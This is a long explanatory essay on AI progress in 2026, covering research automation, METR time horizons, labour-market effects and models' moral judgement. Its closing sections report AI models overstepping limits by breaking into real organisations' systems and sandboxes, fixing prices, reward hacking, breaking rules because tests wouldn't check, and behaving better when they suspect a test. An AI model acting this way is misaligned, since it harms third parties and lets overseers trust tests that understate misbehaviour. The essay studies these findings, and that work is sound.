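In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI agents. They gave the agents two research questions that other researchers had worked on but not published, so there was no paper to copy. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers graded both papers and rejected them. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. The team had recorded its predictions in advance to guard against hindsight bias, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail across the field.

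Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access compete to improve the training of a model. Some made real improvements, but none invented a fundamentally new method. The winning ideas resembled ones already in the research literature. Models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, so it is plausible that later models will do better.

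Small improvements can still add up. A hundred changes that each cut compute by 2% would reduce it by 87% (1 − 0.98^100) if they all worked in combination. But past progress depended heavily on new designs. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 to the change from LSTMs to transformers. Agents that only refine known methods could speed up research for several years and then run short of things to refine.

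The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a reason not to assume that AI can't supply new ideas. But an agent can test a step in a proof by thinking about it or running a quick check, whereas testing a new training method properly can take weeks and thousands of chips, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

### Why more agents may not be enough

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself. In Naam (2026), *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He argues that keeping up the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra describes the same effect, but she thinks AI's help is now growing fast enough to overcome it, at least at Anthropic.

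Naam also argues that impressive AI numbers bring sharply diminishing returns. This can happen with large teams of agents. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, 20 of which must be done in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten agents would need at least 28 hours, and a thousand would need just over 20. More agents can't reduce the 20 hours, but an agent with better judgement could, by choosing experiments that make some of the others unnecessary. Copies of the same model may also produce the same ideas, in which case most of the copies add little.

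OpenAI's figures suggest that an agent's time is worth much less than a person's. In June 2026 its agents worked fewer hours than its human researchers. By its September report, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every one done by people. If an agent's day were as valuable as a person's, total labour would be 4.1 times what people provided alone, and research would be 2.2 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, even without extra chips. But METR found no comparable acceleration in OpenAI's scores on the public capability index. This comparison isn't conclusive, because some of the benefit may not yet have reached released models.

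Naam's estimate has weaknesses too. He published it in September, before METR's report, and wrote then that he saw no runaway acceleration. In November he accepted that Anthropic had sped up, though he thought much of this was the company catching up with its rivals. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. His argument against an explosion doesn't support a plateau either, since he expects AI to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

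### What would decide the question

If the loop is compounding, Anthropic's pace should keep rising over the next year, perhaps to three or four times its old rate by late 2027. If AI has provided a single boost, the pace should stay near double or drift back down as the easier improvements run out. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident that it found them all. Repeating the assessment at OpenAI and Google would help show whether the acceleration is general or reflects one company's recovery.

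A period of flat spending on research compute would be an even better test. If methods kept improving at the new pace without extra chips for experiments, Tadepalli's explanation would look wrong, and AI would look like the main cause of the speed-up. If the pace fell back towards its old rate, increased spending had probably caused much of the speed-up. Investors may force the industry to hold this spending flat within a few years.

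Developers could also run a direct trial by taking agents away from randomly chosen teams for a month and counting how many improvements each team found that still worked in a large model. The survey at OpenAI suggests that researchers would strongly dislike losing their agents, but the trial would measure useful results instead of lines of code, and it wouldn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity.

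Tests of invention like Epoch AI's need a steady supply of methods that people have found but not published, because each new model may have read about the old ones. If agents began to match such methods regularly, the strongest evidence against a self-sustaining loop would be gone. Agents might instead keep failing while AI progress continued to accelerate, which would mean that good engineering and human ideas were enough to sustain it, and that developers still needed people for the ideas.

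## How much human work and practical judgement can AI replace?

AI research is easier to automate than most work because it happens on computers and the people who do it know what agents are good at. Even there, people still supply most of the ideas. Other jobs often involve clients, patients or machinery, so researchers have had to find broader ways to compare AI with workers.

### How METR measures a time horizon

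Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring a model's ability in human working time. METR, where they developed the method, now calculates a time horizon as follows:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours.
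2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. A program fits an S-shaped curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%, which is always shorter.

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. A curve through those two points gives a success rate of 1/(1 + *t*/16) on a task that takes a person *t* hours:

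| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

The top and bottom rows are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody knows whether the trend holds at 95% or 99%, where a business might trust the model to work alone.

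METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate that multiplies them by 17 in a year. But a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do two days of anybody's job. The professionals who set the times were new to each task, and someone who knew the project would often have been much quicker. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

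Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative sample of METR's peers, and that few of the tasks penalise mistakes. The sampling problem affects the horizons more than their growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The lack of penalties could affect both the horizons and their growth.

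### Nine minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam compared these horizons with companies' reports on their own staff's use of AI. According to Naam, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly six hours for Google's model (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI's (33 times as long).

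Naam estimated the longer figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon. Human time was also measured differently, because METR timed newcomers, while the companies estimated how long the work would take their own researchers. METR had expected experts to be up to ten times as fast. If they are ten times as fast, this difference alone would reduce Naam's gaps to about threefold and fourfold.

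The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. Suppose a model performs as in the table above, except that 19% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unclear request. Its 80% horizon would drop from four hours to 12 minutes, while its 50% horizon would drop only from 16 hours to 10 hours. If 15% of tasks failed for such reasons, the 80% horizon would be an hour. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but a small error in that allowance could change the answer a great deal. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's October success rates on longer tasks gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about eight times as long as the 80% horizon.

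Naam also argues that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This claim is harder to judge because people tend to give better agents harder work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of OpenAI's data, reports the company's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they switched to harder tasks, the figures would understate the models' improvement.

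Naam's figures are more useful than METR's to an employer who wants to know what an agent can do unsupervised, because they include failures that happen when nobody has explained the project to the agent. But better instructions and access to the company's records could prevent some of those failures without any improvement in the model, so the gap between the two sets of figures doesn't show that the technology is near its limit.

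### Would a client pay for the result?

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in 2025, tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

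The Remote Labor Index gives a very different impression. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. That averages about 25 hours and $580 a project, although Scale AI gives a median of 11.5 hours and $200. Three people compare the AI's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and decide by majority whether a client would accept the AI's version. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time.

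The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5's score is based on only the 218 projects that evaluators had assessed when the US government restricted access to the model, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Stronger models have been released since.

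The two tests differ mainly in the work they require. A GDPval task comes with the files needed to do it and usually ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Many of the freelance projects in the other test require a working game or a finished video, where one bad scene can spoil the whole video. But clients in both tests never change their minds partway through a task, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a profession.

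An AI agent can be worth trying even if it usually fails. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and a client can first pay $10 for an agent to try it and spend $20 worth of time checking the result. If the agent succeeds 2.5% of the time, trying it first raises the expected cost to $225, because the client nearly always has to hire the freelancer anyway. The expected cost is $198 at a 16% success rate and $130 at 50%. In this example, trying the agent first saves money once its success rate passes 15%, so a modest improvement could shift a lot of work quite quickly.

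Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that top the capability index. A research group's tasks are not very typical of the economy, but the result fits the gap Naam describes between how models perform on benchmarks and in workplaces.

The most extensive evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of over 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. It found little sign of "crashing waves", where AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks. Most progress was broad and continuous, like a rising tide. If that continues, few occupations should suddenly become obsolete, but AI is likely to affect most kinds of text-based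 work. The study only included tasks that a language model could attempt, so we can't draw conclusions from the study about the rest of the economy.

### Forecasting is only part of judgement

Practical judgement means deciding well what to do or believe when no clear test is at hand. Forecasting contests measure skill at deciding what to believe. People and AI systems estimate the probability of events whose outcomes nobody can look up yet, such as an election or a central bank's next decision, and receive a score once the outcome is known.

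AI has almost closed the gap with professional forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament no AI had won before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie, down from 20 in spring 2025.

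This result counts against the idea that AI is good only at subjects with proofs and tests. But in a contest, somebody else has already written the question. A shopkeeper deciding whether to open a second branch has to think of the alternatives, such as selling online, before a sales forecast is useful. Models seem weaker at coming up with those alternatives.

In November 2026, METR tested this directly by adding much longer tasks and open-ended ones to its collection (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models assessed philosophical arguments less well than people did. But METR rates the test designs of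 newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes similar weaknesses. In exercises where expert teams planned biological work with the model's help, it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing research and cited papers with only shallow relevance. The card calls these "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" (quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). People can still make good use of such a system if they supply the judgement themselves. In one exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

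OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing directions and judging quality, although one who works on pretraining was not at all sure the advantage would last. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports a similar weakness in everyday use, where GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

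Judgement is hard to test because the people who set the answers may be wrong. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark asks models about promising directions for AI safety research. thezvi's *AI #195* notes that once a shortcut is removed, successive models score lower, some of them below chance. Random guessing would score at about chance, so the models below that must consistently choose answers that are marked wrong. Newer models may have worse judgement, or they may favour a different approach to the research.

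### Why training favours answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can test a program in seconds and repeat the test millions of times, but a company may need a year to find out whether it hired the right manager, and even then luck affects the result. If one business strategy succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%, telling them apart reliably would take about 1,600 trials of each. An agent can run that many software trials in an afternoon, but no firm can open 3,200 branches to compare two strategies.

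Human graders are slow and expensive, and both human and AI graders can reward work that only looks good. thezvi suspects this has happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user asked for it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on verifiable tasks from its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. On their view, a model could become far better at mathematics without getting much closer to running a hospital.

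Forecasting suggests that AI can learn some kinds of practical judgement. Every forecast can eventually be checked against what happened, and developers can train a model on thousands of past questions whose outcomes it hasn't seen. Other decisions can be checked in part. Hospitals have records of which patients came back, and publishers of which manuscripts sold, although these don't show what would have happened if they had decided differently. Where such records are plentiful, AI's judgement will probably improve quickly. Developers have much less to train on where decisions are rare and each one is different, as in setting a company's strategy. It is still disputed how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to these decisions, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in AI's performance on them to remain hard to establish.

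### The work that stays human limits the gain

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI can do eight hours of that work instantly. A worker can then finish at most five jobs in the time one used to take, because each still needs two hours of human work. In general, if people still do a fraction *h* of the work, output per worker can rise to at most 1/*h* times its previous level. The limit is tenfold if AI does 90% of the work and a hundredfold if it does 99%. If the worker in the first example also needs an hour to check the AI's work, each job takes three hours of human work and the limit falls from fivefold to about 3.3-fold.

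The last few tasks that AI can't do therefore matter more than the many it can, and they become more valuable because the rest of the work can't be finished without them. The effect on employment depends on demand. If each worker produces five times as much and customers want only twice as much, the employer needs 40% of the staff. If lower prices lead customers to buy six times as much, the employer needs to hire.

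Even when AI can do a task, people may do it more cheaply. METR calls the budget at which the two are equally cost-effective the expenditure horizon, and has tried to measure it using the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors need roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour and computing, for each 1% improvement in speed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 for each run. The best two improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Above those budgets, people were better value. The models were older than GPT-6 Astra, and the competitors had already found the easy improvements, so the horizon may be much higher now.

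### Comparative advantage and wages

A person can remain employable even if AI is better at everything. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, contrasts the rise in the Remote Labor Index with this possibility, which economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce either 100 data analyses or 20 client letters, while a person can produce either 5 analyses or 4 letters. In the time it takes to write one letter, the AI system could do five analyses, but the person could do only 1.25. Total output is therefore higher if the person writes letters and the AI system does analyses.

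But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage. The person's four letters an hour save the AI system 12 minutes. If an hour of the system's time costs $100, no employer should pay the person more than $20 an hour. If computing gets cheaper and the system's hour costs $10, that limit falls to $2. Comparative advantage therefore protects human wages only while computing power is scarce enough to be expensive.

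In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models a whole economy, assuming that AI can do all work given enough computing power. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more and more of it. Energy production and science might be examples. Other work, such as some hospitality or art, is supplementary, and growth doesn't depend on it. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker.

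In Restrepo's model this cost doesn't have to be low. If extra computing is very productive, work that frees some up will be well paid. But output keeps growing with computing power while total wages don't, so labour's share of income tends to zero. If total wages stayed at $60 while the economy grew from $100 to $10,000, workers could be as well off as before, but they would receive 0.6% of income instead of 60%.

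Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a gloomier conclusion in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. As machines take over simple tasks, wages can rise for a time, because new machinery makes the remaining human work more productive. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, AI eventually does all of them and wages collapse. If there are always harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. Economists can't tell us which assumption is right, because that depends on whether AI's abilities plateau.

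Both models leave out some risks, such as data centres competing with people for land and energy. If this competition raised electricity or housing prices, a worker whose pay held steady could still become poorer.

### Adoption and jobs in 2026

So far AI has spread through the workplace more slowly than its test scores have risen. A quarter of American businesses use it, but over 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit.

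Caution explains part of this. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record for AI autonomy won't by itself persuade large American companies to hand over control. A firm that uses AI also has to reorganise its work and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

Detailed studies of employment have found different effects, and they cover a period before the agents of 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records. It found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard,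 found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both findings could be right, because beginners are a small share of all workers and an average near zero could conceal a loss for them.

Physical work has changed even less. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings, such as an untidy home. Self-driving cars are the main exception, and now operate on a large scale with promising early safety records. Language models learned from a vast stock of text, but there is no comparable record of physical skills, such as judging how much force to use on a rusty pipe.

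### If models stopped improving today

Much work would still change after a plateau. Companies would spend years connecting today's models to their records, and the price of using them would keep falling. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home. Those jobs are a reasonable stand-in for jobs done mostly on computers.

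Suppose present-day AI could help with half the work in those jobs and save 60% of the time that work takes, even after counting the time spent checking its output. That would free 11% of all working time in the economy (0.37 × 0.5 × 0.6). Output per hour would rise by about 12%, or a little over 1% a year if the change took a decade. If AI helped with a quarter of the work, it would free about 6% of working time. If it helped with three-quarters and saved 80% of the time, it would free 22%.

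Those assumptions are guesses, but even at the highest figure, people would still do more than three-quarters of today's work. The effects would vary widely between occupations. Translators and junior programmers could lose much of their work, while electricians might notice little change. If progress stopped permanently now, AI would therefore be an important but ordinary technology, and most people would still need a job and be able to find one.

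### If they don't stop

Continued progress would weaken some of the reasons to employ people. Better robots would do more of the physical work, and cheaper computing would lower the wage at which a person is worth hiring. AI's judgement would improve wherever records of past decisions exist. These obstacles to replacing people need not be permanent, although building enough robots and power stations could take decades.

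Legal and customary barriers to replacing people could last longer. Rules that reserve certain decisions for a licensed doctor or a human judge would keep some people employed, but a rule that requires a human signature supports very few jobs if one person can sign for the work of a thousand AI agents.

People may also want a human to do the work. Chess programs have been better than any human for about two decades, yet fans still follow human grandmasters. Chess supports only a small number of professionals, but the same preference might apply to teachers, carers, priests and musicians. If it does, their pay could rise even as machines do everything else more cheaply. The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to play as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' wages have risen along with everyone else's,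 because musicians would otherwise have found other jobs.

That mechanism depends on musicians having other well-paid jobs to leave for. If AI did those jobs, a quartet's fees would depend entirely on what its audience was willing and able to pay to hear people play. Listeners who lived on wages would have less to spend, so much of the demand for human work would come from people who owned the machines or received a share of the income from them.

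## How far are AI systems from human morality and conscience?

People want human carers, judges and priests to have a conscience. AI systems already know a great deal about moral norms, but being moral takes more than knowledge. Suppose an accountant notices that her firm has billed a client twice. She knows that firms shouldn't keep money they aren't owed, but she has to judge whether the second bill is a mistake and whom to tell. Then she has to act on her judgement, even if it costs her a bonus. She may also care about doing the right thing, in which case keeping quiet would trouble her even if nobody could find out.

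Even people can know and judge what is right without caring about it or acting on it. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio (1991) studied a patient, EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in surgery for a brain tumour. Afterwards he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced twice. Yet he did as well as healthy people on tests of how to resolve moral dilemmas and other social problems. What people say about moral problems is therefore a poor guide to how they will live, and the same may be true of machines.

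### What is a conscience?

Immanuel Kant compared conscience to a court inside the mind, in which a person is both the accused and the judge. On this account, conscience is how people judge their own conduct by standards they already hold. Those standards can come from somewhere other than conscience, such as reason, religion or upbringing.

Other philosophers treat conscience mainly as a source of motivation. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, thought conscience had authority over our other motives even when it lacked the power to overrule them. John Stuart Mill described it as a pain we feel when we violate a duty. Such guilt helps people keep to their standards when nobody would punish them, and prompts them to apologise and make amends. Conscience can also mean integrity, or keeping to one's deepest commitments under pressure. Laws that let pacifists refuse to fight protect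 conscience in this sense.

A conscience can be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but feels guilty, because he grew up believing that helping a slave escape was theft. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to argue that sympathy is sometimes a better guide than conscience. An AI system that reliably followed its standards could therefore still do great harm if those standards were bad.

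Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that people should never leave some decisions to machines. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement. He thought people learn what matters by growing up in a human body among other people, which no computer does. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he concluded that people shouldn't give them tasks that demand wisdom. His objection was partly moral, so it would still apply to a program that performed well as a judge.

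The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), after deep learning had begun to succeed. He accepts that computers may far surpass people at what he calls reckoning, which includes calculating, classifying and predicting. Judgment, in his sense, also requires a commitment to the world itself and not merely to a description of it. Smith says computers lack this commitment and, in a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland, don't give a damn. A medical system with judgment would care about the patient's health, and would distrust its records if they conflicted with the patient's condition.

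This objection differs from the pattern-fitting argument, because a system could represent the world accurately and still not care about it. In practice, one sign that a system cares about an outcome would be that it notices when a good score and a good outcome differ, and pursues the outcome.

### How well do models judge moral cases?

Early attempts to automate moral judgement copied particular people's verdicts. A medical ethicist trained a program called MedEthEx by working through cases, such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly it bore on four duties, including respect for autonomy and avoiding harm, then said which response was right. The program searched for a rule that would explain all her verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that the program could only approximate one ethicist's advice and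 couldn't learn from two who disagreed.

The Allen Institute for AI took a broader approach in 2021 with Delphi, a neural network trained on 1.7 million examples of ordinary people's moral judgements. Human checkers agreed with up to 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 without special training. Delphi took some account of context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. When the institute put Delphi online, users soon found that adding a reassuring phrase could reverse its answer. For example, it classed genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. The 92.1% figure came from questions like those in the training data, so it was a poor guide to how Delphi would handle misleading ones.

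General-purpose chatbots now give much fuller answers, and readers like them. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), by Danica Dillion and colleagues, 900 American participants rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 299 American adults similarly preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to other people's without knowing which were which. When they were then asked to guess which evaluations were GPT-4's, they did better than chance, perhaps because the model's answers seemed too good.

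These ratings measure how convincing the advice is, and fluent writing can raise them. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style to reduce this effect. Even without differences in style, readers may prefer advice that agrees with what they already think, whereas a good adviser sometimes has to tell people they are in the wrong.

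Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, but researchers can check whether a model's answers are consistent. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But when breaking a moral rule would have done more good overall, the models favoured doing nothing even more strongly than the people did.

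In a second experiment, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" however the researchers worded the question. Suppose you ask a model with this bias whether you should report a colleague's fraud, and it says no. If you ask whether you should keep quiet about the fraud, it may say no again, giving you the opposite advice on the same facts. The human participants didn't show this bias. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training had probably caused both biases.

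*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". It concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of language models didn't hold up.

All these studies used models much weaker than today's, which may be more consistent. People are inconsistent too. They are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several by diverting a runaway trolley than by pushing someone in front of it, and *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models reproduced this difference. But some philosophers think that pushing a person really is worse. Answers that change with an option's label are clearly a fault, because nobody thinks the label affects what is right.

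A model could also be perfectly consistent because it had memorised the usual arguments. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind call for tests of whether a model responds to the considerations that make an answer right. They suggest using unusual cases that resemble familiar ones. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his son can have a child. A model that relied on surface resemblance might object that this is incest, although the usual objections to incest don't apply. A competent adviser would instead discuss matters such as what it would mean for the child to have a grandfather who is also a biological father.

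### What models do when a task gets difficult

A model can describe an action as wrong and still do it. Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, but when it ran a business in a test, it fixed prices and justified doing so. Anthropic gives this example in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

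Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept trying to complete the task when this could cause harm. It also found that they reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence without the task history, they were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Another model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but in most reruns it carried on.

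People who badly want to finish a job also find reasons why the rules don't apply to them, but in cases like these their conscience ought to stop them. The models kept to their assigned task and did not try to hide what they had done, so they were not pursuing secret aims of their own.

Anthropic also looked for milder versions of this reasoning in Mythos 5's training, and flagged about 2–3% of episodes. In 42% of these, the model recognised that it was breaking a rule but reasoned that the tests wouldn't check, whereas a conscience is supposed to work even when nobody checks.

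To compare models, Anthropic recreated the most serious incident in a simulation. In 82% of runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that their surroundings were fake, which was true this time.

Later models did much better in a related test, which placed them in a deliberately weak sandbox (an enclosed environment meant to contain a model's actions). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

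Some developers' models cheat far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan measured how often agents reward hack, which means exploiting a flaw in a check to pass it without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. By Smith's standard, the models with high rates lack judgment, because they pursue the score even when it no longer measures anything useful.

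Even a low rate of cheating matters for an agent that works all day. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is 55% (1 − 0.992^100). If the chance at each opportunity is 4.1%, that rises to 98%.

### When a model suspects a test

These improvements are reassuring only if the models behave equally well outside tests. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to report full results from scenarios that tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail and other crimes, because the model so often recognised the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

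The problem has grown since then. Anthropic's auditors examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its words. They found evidence in 43% of their transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence an important choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or whether for better or worse.

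*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in its instructions said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only slightly, from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more widely, Fable 5.2 cheats less than Fable 5.1 even when nobody mentions a test, but part of its good behaviour depends on being told that it is being measured.

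A test could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and misbehaves in 1% of those, and its rate of misbehaviour across all test runs is 3%. It must then misbehave in 21% of the other runs, because 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%. If it never suspected a test in real use, its true rate would be 21%, seven times the measured one.

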